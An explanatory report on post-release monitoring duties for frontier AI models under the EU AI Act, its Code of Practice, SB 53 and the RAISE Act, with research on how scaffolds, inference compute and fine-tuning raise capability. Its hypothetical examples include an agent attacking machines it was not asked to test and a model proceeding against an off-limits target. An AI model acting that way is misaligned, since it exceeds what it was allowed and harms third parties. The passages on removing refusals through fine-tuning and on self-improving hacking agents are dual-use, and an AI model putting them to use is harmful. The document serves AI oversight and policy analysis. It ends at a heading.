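# Duties to monitor and reassess frontier AI models after release

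## The laws and the code that apply after a model is released

Duties to monitor and reassess frontier AI models require the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models to continue examining a model after its release, keep its documentation current and report serious harm. Four instruments contain most of these duties. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published a few weeks earlier, describes in detail how a developer can comply. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In all four, the duties fall mainly on the company that trained the model, although other companies build a great deal on top of a released model, and what they build affects what it can do.

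### A model, a scaffold and a fine-tuned copy

Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access to it through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers and receive the model's answers. One customer is a security company that wants to offer an agent (a program that works through a long task on its own) to find weaknesses in its clients' computer networks.

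A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. When the security company uses the API, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some developers publish their weights instead, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter a copy.

The security company will probably start with a scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model. The scaffold gives the model a command line and a browser, breaks the job into planned steps, keeps notes from one step to the next and lets the model retry when an attempt fails. It does not change the model's weights. If the scaffold is not enough, the company can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for instance on a few thousand records of successful network tests. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the agent then runs on a model that differs from the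 one the developer tested. Fine-tuning through an API usually takes place on the developer's own servers, so the developer knows about it, but a developer that has published its weights may never learn that someone has fine-tuned them. Either method may let the agent do things that the bare model could not do in the developer's tests.

### The AI Act

The AI Act covers every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, and calls such a company a "provider". Under Article 2, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company can be based in the EU or elsewhere. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* summarises the definition of a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different downstream products. The European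 Commission's guidelines add a rough size threshold of more than 10^23 training operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

Article 53 requires all of these providers to document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, and have a copyright policy. The Code has a standard form for this documentation, which signatories complete before release and then keep current, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. In the running example, the security company could ask for the documentation and would normally get it within 14 days.

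Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the Act's definition of that risk beside the article. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the products and companies that depend on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of financial loss.

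The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubted that this threshold would remain suitable for long. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but that, according to estimates, hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

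Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties, as listed by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The wording of the risk duty matters most for the period after release. SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) gives the text, which covers risks that may come from developing a model, placing it on the market "or the use" of it. Models are used mostly after release and mostly by people other than the provider, so the binding law already applies after the release date, although Article 55 sets no timetable for reassessment.

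These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them, for example by demanding information or access to a model, since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is meant to simplify how the Act works in practice. It did not change the duties on general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55. The one change in this part of the Act is to Article 56(6), on codes of practice. Under the new text, the Commission assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view of the code's adequacy, after giving great weight to the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit. A recital restates that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose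 models, which it does through its AI Office.

### The Code and its signatories

Article 55 is short, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code that turns it into concrete steps. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. From here on, "the Code" means that chapter.

A developer that signs the Code takes on commitments that the Act does not spell out, and in return gets an easier way to show that it complies. Under Article 55(2), as given in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard with official status), but only such a standard gives rise to a "presumption of conformity". CSET uses that term for the benefit of signing the Code, which overstates it. The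 objectives of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

Whether a company signs the Code still has a considerable practical effect. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, including questions about how it has modified them over their lifetime. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and a revised Code binds only those who sign the revision.

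By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Some companies on the list have no model above 10^25 operations. Such a provider may still sign the Safety and Security chapter if it specifies the models to which it will apply the measures.

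Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainty and objected that the Code went further than the Act, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. A year later Meta signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, which is discussed in PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). Under Article 55, Meta still has the same four duties as OpenAI or Google if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, but it has to persuade the Commission by other means that it fulfils them.

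The Code applies to models and not to AI systems, the Act's term for finished products such as the security company's agent. The security company therefore has no commitments under the Code as long as it only writes a scaffold. Developers that sign the Code accept in a recital that their risk assessment should consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture and other software into which the model may be integrated, and the computing power available when it runs. A recital guides how the commitments are read but does not create one, so what developers must assess depends on the measures that follow it.

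### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The two state laws use nearly the same vocabulary because New York adopted California's. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with the legislature. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought the law much closer to SB 53, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

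Both laws apply to "frontier models". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have further duties, and the main one is to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

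The compute threshold in the California and New York laws is ten times as high as the EU's, and it is part of the definition of a frontier model, whereas the EU's creates a presumption. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train falls under Article 55 but outside both state laws, however capable it is. A start-up with revenue of $80 million and a model of 2 × 10^26 operations would have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents in both states, but it would not need a safety framework. If the developer in the running example has a model of that size and revenue of $2 billion, it has all the duties in both states. Neither law treats the security company as a frontier developer, because it has only built a scaffold around another company's model.

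The harm that both laws aim at is "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
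- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither does lawful activity of the federal government. Harm from a model "in combination with other software" is also excluded if the model did not materially contribute to it. This last exclusion is clearly relevant to scaffolds.

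Catastrophic risk is much narrower than systemic risk. Signatories of the Code must always assess certain risks, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and manipulation has no counterpart on the state list. If criminals could use the security company's agent to break into hospitals, the developer would have to cover that in its systemic-risk assessment under the Code straight away. In California it becomes a catastrophic risk only if the agent would act without meaningful human oversight and a single attack could foreseeably pass one of the two thresholds.

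The laws differ mostly in scope and administration. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities. California's SB 53 has neither limit, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. In both states, the attorney general brings the cases. At the federal level there is only a voluntary pact, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of September 2026, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

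### Continuous assessment and disclosure at release

The main difference between the European and American rules appears when nothing significant has happened since release, for example when a developer released its model six months ago, has not altered it since, and knows of no serious harm.

Under Measure 1.2, providers that have signed the Code assess systemic risk continuously throughout a model's life, including after release. They run lighter evaluations at trigger points set in advance, which may depend on the time elapsed, who has access, or the computing power the model uses when it runs. They also gather information about the model in use, which the Code calls post-market monitoring, and take account of serious incidents. If any of this gives cause for concern, they widen the assessment or repeat the full process, without redoing the parts of earlier assessments that still hold.

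California requires no new public document about that model until the developer deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of this one. The developer already published a transparency report when it deployed the model, with summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Otherwise it has to report any critical safety incident, within 15 days in California and, from January, within 72 hours in New York. Monitoring therefore relies largely on reports of things that have already gone wrong. California's legislature seems to have chosen this design knowingly, since one of its findings in SB 53 is that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor the effects of AI after deployment.

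Both states do require a large frontier developer to review its safety framework every year and to regularly send the regulator summaries of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. The developer must also follow its framework, so if the framework promises periodic retesting, the developer is legally required to retest. But the laws let the developer decide whether to make that promise. Gluck observes that neither law explicitly requires any particular test, before or after release.

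In the EU, the duty to keep assessing a model after release is firmest for developers who voluntarily signed the Code. The Code covers the entire life of the model, while Article 55 refers only to its use. Most of the results are also not made public. Signatories send their reports on a model's risks to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only under limited conditions, which CSET criticises. California requires less assessment after release, but the public can read a summary of what the developer did before release.

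| Instrument | Models covered | Status in December 2026 | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose models on the EU market (guideline: over 10^23 training operations) | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | As for Article 53 | European Commission, through the AI Office |
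| The Code, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories' models with systemic risk | Voluntary; published 10 July 2025 | AI Office monitors adherence |
| SB 53 (California) | Models above 10^26 operations; further duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | In force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces |

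## How a released model gains capability without its developer changing it

Before release, a developer tests a model in a particular setup, with certain prompts and tools, a limit on computation and a set number of attempts. After release, customers choose the setup and can keep improving it while the weights stay the same. ARC Prize's *Results*, the official table for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, lists Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, at 30.16%. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, ran the same model in its own scaffold and scored 99.95%. The two runs may not have used the same games, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who relied on the official score would probably have badly underestimated what a customer could get the model to do.

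### Compute-equivalent gain

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because five more points may be a small step on one and a large step on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It states how much more training compute would have given the same improvement. The calculation has three steps:

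1. Measure the benchmark score of a model whose training took an amount of compute C.
2. Add the enhancement, such as a tool or a better prompt, and measure the score again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C.

Toolformer, a small language model with 6.7 billion weights, is one example. Its makers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, which took about 0.1% of the compute of its original training. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute, so the fine-tuning improved Toolformer's performance on these questions by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

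Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Other techniques need no training but make each answer much more expensive.

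| Route | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
| Tools | Fine-tuning the model to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Scaffold with several copies of a model | An agent that gives sub-tasks to copies of itself and keeps a memory | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
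| More computation per answer | Generating 100 solutions and picking the best with a second, specially trained model | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning | Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other papers and ran no experiments themselves. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative taken together. Each gain also applies only to the benchmark on which it was measured. A calculator, for example, makes a model better at arithmetic, whereas five times the training compute would make it better at nearly everything.

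*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a "purported" threefold yearly increase in effective training compute from enhancements made after training. At that rate, a model's effective training compute would be about 1.7 times its assessed level six months after the assessment, and 3 times that level after a year. This probably overstates the gain for any one released model, since some of these enhancements reach users only as part of a new model.

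### The routes, from prompting to fine-tuning

Better prompting is the simplest route, because the customer changes only the text the model receives. The security company from the running example might add three records of successful network tests to its prompt, and the model could follow their method. Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain from a few solved examples at more than 26 on one language benchmark and lower on others.

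Tools let a model do things that it does badly, or cannot do at all, with text alone. With a command line, the company's agent can run a program against a server and read the result. Recent models also build their own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from September 2026, in which testers gave OpenAI's model a place to run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions.

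An agent scaffold also controls the model's input at each step, so on a long task it can determine whether that input includes a record of what the model has already tried.

A customer can also pay for more computation per answer by letting the model work longer or try more often. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Extra attempts are most useful when success is easy to recognise, as it usually is in hacking, because the attacker can tell whether they got in.

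For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models with far larger budgets of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than published tests normally allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, the limit rose from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. All the models ran in the same simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work when it became too long and accepted up to 999 answers per attempt. Scores on that exam, on advanced mathematics and on command-line tasks kept rising well beyond the usual budget, although some other benchmarks showed weaker gains. Larger budgets also raised scores in two sets of cybersecurity tests, which covered ten models. In these tests the model learned whether it had succeeded, a condition that many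 real users cannot reproduce but hackers often can.

At large token budgets, the newer models usually solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A developer that keeps the same token limit from one generation to the next may therefore miss more of each new model's capability. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in computation at the time of use is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. A hundredfold increase is then worth 10^1.4, or about 25 times the training compute. With that increase, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, could perform like one trained with 1.25 × 10^26, which is above the threshold in California and New York too. The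 extra computation would not bring the model over any of these thresholds, because they count only training operations. The rule is very rough, because the benefit depends heavily on the task.

Several models, or several copies of one model, can also share the work. One might plan an intrusion test, others carry out parts of it, and another check the results. McFadyen and colleagues examined a simpler version, in which copies of a model attempt the same task separately. This worked best on questions that need only knowledge and reasoning, and worst on tasks where each action changes the environment, as in a computer network. The copies did not cooperate, so the result is little evidence of how organised teams of agents would perform.

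Fine-tuning by others varies more in its effect than any other route. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on that skill and none on many language benchmarks. Fine-tuning usually takes far less than one-third of the original training compute, the level at which the Commission's guidelines treat a downstream modifier as the provider of a new model.

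Fine-tuning may also remove refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compared security agents on attack and defence tasks, found that refusals can largely determine the attack scores of models such as GPT-5.6. A low attack score may mean that the model refused the task, and someone with the weights may be able to train it not to refuse.

### Security agents built on one model

The clearest evidence for the running example comes from an experiment that measured how far an attacker could improve an agent, starting from one model and one scaffold. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, in an existing scaffold for security tasks. The tasks were "capture the flag" exercises from a competition for high-school students, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text,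 for example by decrypting a file or exploiting a flaw in a program. The researchers used 54 tasks to develop improvements and kept 36 for the final test.

The imagined attacker had eight GPU-hours, which is one H100 chip running for a working day, and no help from people or stronger models. There were five ways to spend that time:

- start each task again after a failure, up to a set number of attempts
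- allow more steps within each attempt
- have the model rewrite its own prompt after reading the record of its last failure
- have the model redesign the scaffold's workflow, using its results on the development tasks
- fine-tune the model on its own successful solutions

Only fine-tuning changes the weights. Performance on the test tasks rose within the budget by more than 40% relative to the starting point, so an agent that had solved half the tasks would now solve more than 70%.

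Wei and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several allowed repeated attempts, but none let the model rewrite its prompt or workflow or learn from its own successes. An attacker with one chip and a day to work could therefore have gone beyond what those tests covered.

The experiment has limits. The tasks were easy by professional standards, and additional attempts and steps brought diminishing gains. Real targets also react to failed attempts. If a login page locks an account after several failures, an attacker cannot start over hundreds of times and would have to practise on a copy of the system, then succeed on the first try against the real one.

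*CyberEvolver* (2026), a later experiment, tested a way to get past the point where repeated attempts stop helping. Attempts with a fixed scaffold all follow the same plan and the same rules for using tools, so they tend to fail in similar ways. The CyberEvolver program diagnoses why an attempt failed, changes the scaffold accordingly, and keeps several promising versions to develop further. On capture-the-flag, penetration-testing and vulnerability-exploitation benchmarks, it solved more tasks than the original scaffold did in 16 attempts. Either the security company or a criminal could use the same method on a client's network without changing the model's weights.

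### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the benchmark's standard setup and 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. No model had reached 100% before. The benchmark places a model in turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal, and scores it partly on how few actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

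The two setups differ in what the model retains between requests. In the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

ARC Prize published more detailed results for the September 2026 version of GPT-6 Astra. The results show the score and total cost of each run at different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

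| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

In the standard setup, maximum effort gave more than three times the score of low effort. In the adapted setup, effort made little difference to the score, and even the most expensive run cost less than the cheapest run in the standard setup. A developer that tried to detect risky use by flagging customers with unusually high computing bills would miss this kind of gain.

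OpenAI had already noticed the effect in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when testers switched on the same two features, with about one-sixth as many output tokens. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already had both features on, so the standard test understated the capability available to ordinary users. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between companies fair. That is a good reason for a ranking, but the higher score is more relevant to a risk assessment because an attacker would choose the setup that works best.

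The 30-point difference in the Astra result is weaker evidence of capability gains after release than it appears. OpenAI designed the features and could have tested the model with them before release. Solving puzzle games is also not dangerous in itself, and the same features might help much less in a laboratory or a hospital network.

### Better testing and newer models

Scaffolds may matter less as developers build their benefits into the models. In 2023 a user had to ask a model to think step by step, and Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 9 from doing so. Developers have since trained models to reason this way without being asked. The maze programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself suggest that something similar is happening with tools.

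The ARC-AGI-3 scores only partly fit this view. The difference between the two setups was 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model from November 2026, leads the standard setup with 81.2%, and its score in ARC Prize's official table is about 17 points higher, at 97.72%. But no score can exceed 100%, so the possible difference shrinks as the standard score rises. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from October, still had a difference of about 48 points, with 49.8% in the standard setup and 97.5% in the adapted one. The UK institute's results are evidence against this view, since newer models made better use of large budgets.

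More computation also does not help with every task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, it improved the attack results of some models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but it did not improve the investigation of security alerts in the same way. Success in those investigations depended more on disciplined tool use and finding the right records.

A stronger objection is that good elicitation before release would already find much of the gain. Eight GPU-hours is very little compute for a company that trains frontier models, and it could run all five of Wei and colleagues' methods before release. Some of what looks like new capability after release is capability that the original test missed. The Code has its own standard for elicitation, and some developers describe similar work in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that prepares its test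 version to account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that a particular attacker might use. The review gave that developer's framework only 25% on this point and recommended more detail on how the developer does this.

Even thorough elicitation is limited to the methods known at the time. A developer that tested a model in 2025 could not have used CyberEvolver, which appeared in May 2026, but anyone who still has access to that model can now use CyberEvolver with it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the capability level considered dangerous. They could not say how large the buffer should be, because it was unclear how much several enhancements add in combination, or how the gains change as models grow.

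## What developers must watch for after release

Some methods of improving an agent, such as CyberEvolver, appear only after a model's release, so the developer has to keep checking to find out what they add. Signatories of the Code commit to do this in Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no comparable duty. A developer sees far more of what happens on its own servers than of what people do with downloaded weights, so how much it can find out also depends on how it released the model.

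### The purposes of monitoring

At release, a signatory has concluded that each systemic risk from the model is acceptable and has explained why in its Model Report. Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's text of the Code then requires it to gather information that helps it judge whether a risk has become unacceptable and whether the report needs an update.

Signatories also promise their "best efforts" to gather the information they use to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They define the tiers for each risk, mainly by what a model can do. If agents that customers run on the current model are improving quickly, the developer may have such a model sooner than it expected.

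Monitoring is part of the analysis of each systemic risk. A developer that watched closely for help with biological weapons and ignored hacking would therefore fall short on cyber offence. For each risk, it has to gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects. With the security company's agent, these could be:

- **Capabilities:** the agent can now break into a type of server that defeated it at release.
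- **Propensities:** it tends to attack machines that the client did not ask it to test.
- **Affordances:** it has a command line, a large computing budget and nobody checking its steps.
- **Effects:** hospitals report more break-ins of a kind that the agent makes easier.

The Code lists access to tools and computing power as affordances, so information about a powerful new scaffold is relevant to a developer's monitoring. It is harder to say how much effort the developer must put into finding such information. Measure 3.5 calls for "appropriate" monitoring, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The measure sets no minimum number of records, staff or checks per year.

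### The eleven example methods

Signatories must consider eleven example methods, but they do not have to use every one.

| Method | What the developer might learn about the security agent |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | The agent now finishes jobs that it used to abandon |
| Offering reporting channels, which can be anonymous | An employee says that a client tests networks it does not own |
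| Providing forms for incident reports | The agent shut down a hospital's server |
| Paying bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) | A certain prompt gets past the model's refusals |
| Setting up community evaluations and public leaderboards | A new scaffold doubles the model's score on a hacking benchmark |
| Talking frequently with affected groups | Hospital technicians are seeing a new kind of attack |
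| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Someone has published a scaffold made for break-ins |
| Supporting research by academics, civil society, regulators or independent researchers | A few hours of fine-tuning make the agent much better |
| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that preserve privacy | Typical jobs now run for hours instead of minutes |
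| Collecting information on breaches of the usage rules and the incidents they cause | Several customers with closed accounts used the same method |
| Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | The model recognised that a target was off limits and went on |

Public leaderboards have already produced information about how models perform with outside scaffolds. Anthropic could learn of Strands Agents' near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with Claude Opus 5 without seeing any customer's data. But leaderboards show only what people choose to publish. A criminal group with an equally good scaffold would keep it secret, so the developer would have to find signs of it in its own logs or in the group's attacks.

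One part of the measure firmly requires signatories to monitor their own models as part of any products they offer that contain them. For OpenAI, these products include ChatGPT and Codex, which already had the two features that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. A developer that monitored only the bare model would have missed the features' effect. The requirement does not cover the security company's agent, because another company provides it, so the developer has to rely on the example methods to learn about that agent.

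The AI Office has encouraged signatories to study how people use their models. At a meeting with them on 17 July 2026, it presented how analysing usage after release can support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The presentation makes it harder for a signatory to argue that testing before release is enough, although it created no new duty.

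The AI Office may not be well placed to do this monitoring itself. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote in a July 2025 statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that nobody at the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a separate foresight unit.

### Access for independent evaluators

Signatories also have to let outsiders examine a released model. Measure 3.5 requires them to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

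- the most capable version on the market, judged separately for each systemic risk
- that version's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, if it has one
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, together with its chain of thought where available

The version with the fewest safeguards may be a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Ordinary customers usually cannot get it. An evaluator with access can measure what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

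An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The developer must publish criteria for choosing among applicants, and can set stricter criteria and security rules for the less protected versions. It can provide access through an API, on site, on its own hardware or by publishing the weights.

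This access could reveal a good deal about the capabilities that others add to a model, because evaluators can try scaffolds that did not exist at release. However, the measure doesn't require them to do so, and it doesn't specify how many evaluators or how much computing power would be "adequate". An evaluator with only enough credit for a few hundred short tests could not repeat the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, which used very large token budgets.

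A developer owes no access for a risk on which the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or a later one that has been through the full assessment. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The newer model then has to meet three conditions:

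1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

The exemption makes sense for a cheaper, weaker version of an existing model, but less so if the newer model benefits more from scaffolds. Two models can score equally well on a simple test while one gets much further with a large token budget, as the newer models in the UK institute's study usually did. If the developer knows of such a difference, the last condition should rule out the exemption, but a light benchmark would probably not reveal it.

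Evaluators often publish findings that a developer would prefer to keep private. Signatories therefore promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Suing an evaluator would be legal retaliation, and blocking its account would probably be technical retaliation. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They also must not deliberately access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they must collect as little as possible and delete it as soon as the law allows.

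Evaluators must also follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure cannot let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Measure 3.5 does not specify who decides whether that exception applies, so a developer and an evaluator could disagree about whether it covers a detailed description of a new attack.

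Signatories can use the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. They may not train their models on the tests without permission. A model trained on the tests might learn the answers, and its later scores would be a poor measure of its real ability.

### Lighter tests at trigger points

Monitoring mostly gathers other people's observations of a model. Under Measure 1.2, signatories must also keep testing the model themselves, at trigger points they choose in advance. Their safety frameworks must describe and justify these points, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy of each framework within five business days of its approval.

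The developer in the running example might decide to test its model for hacking ability every three months, before it opens access from vetted customers to everyone, and before it raises the token limit from 1 million to 5 million. The Code doesn't set an interval. Its examples of triggers for testing include affordances such as tools, but a scaffold that someone else publishes counts as a trigger only if the developer has chosen to treat it as one.

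These tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's standard for full evaluations in Appendix 3, which includes its rules on elicitation. This keeps frequent testing affordable, but the tests can miss gains that come from outside the model. A developer that reruns the same test in the same scaffold on unchanged weights will get the same score, apart from chance, even if customers' agents have become twice as good.

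To detect such a gain, the developer has to update the test setup. For example, it could run the same 50 hacking tasks each quarter in both its own scaffold and the best publicly available one. A rise in the score with the public scaffold would show what customers can add. Measure 1.2 does not spell out this step, but it requires "appropriate" trigger points, and signatories have agreed to interpret all measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore reasonably argue that a test that cannot detect change is not enough.

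### Incident detection and internal use in the state laws

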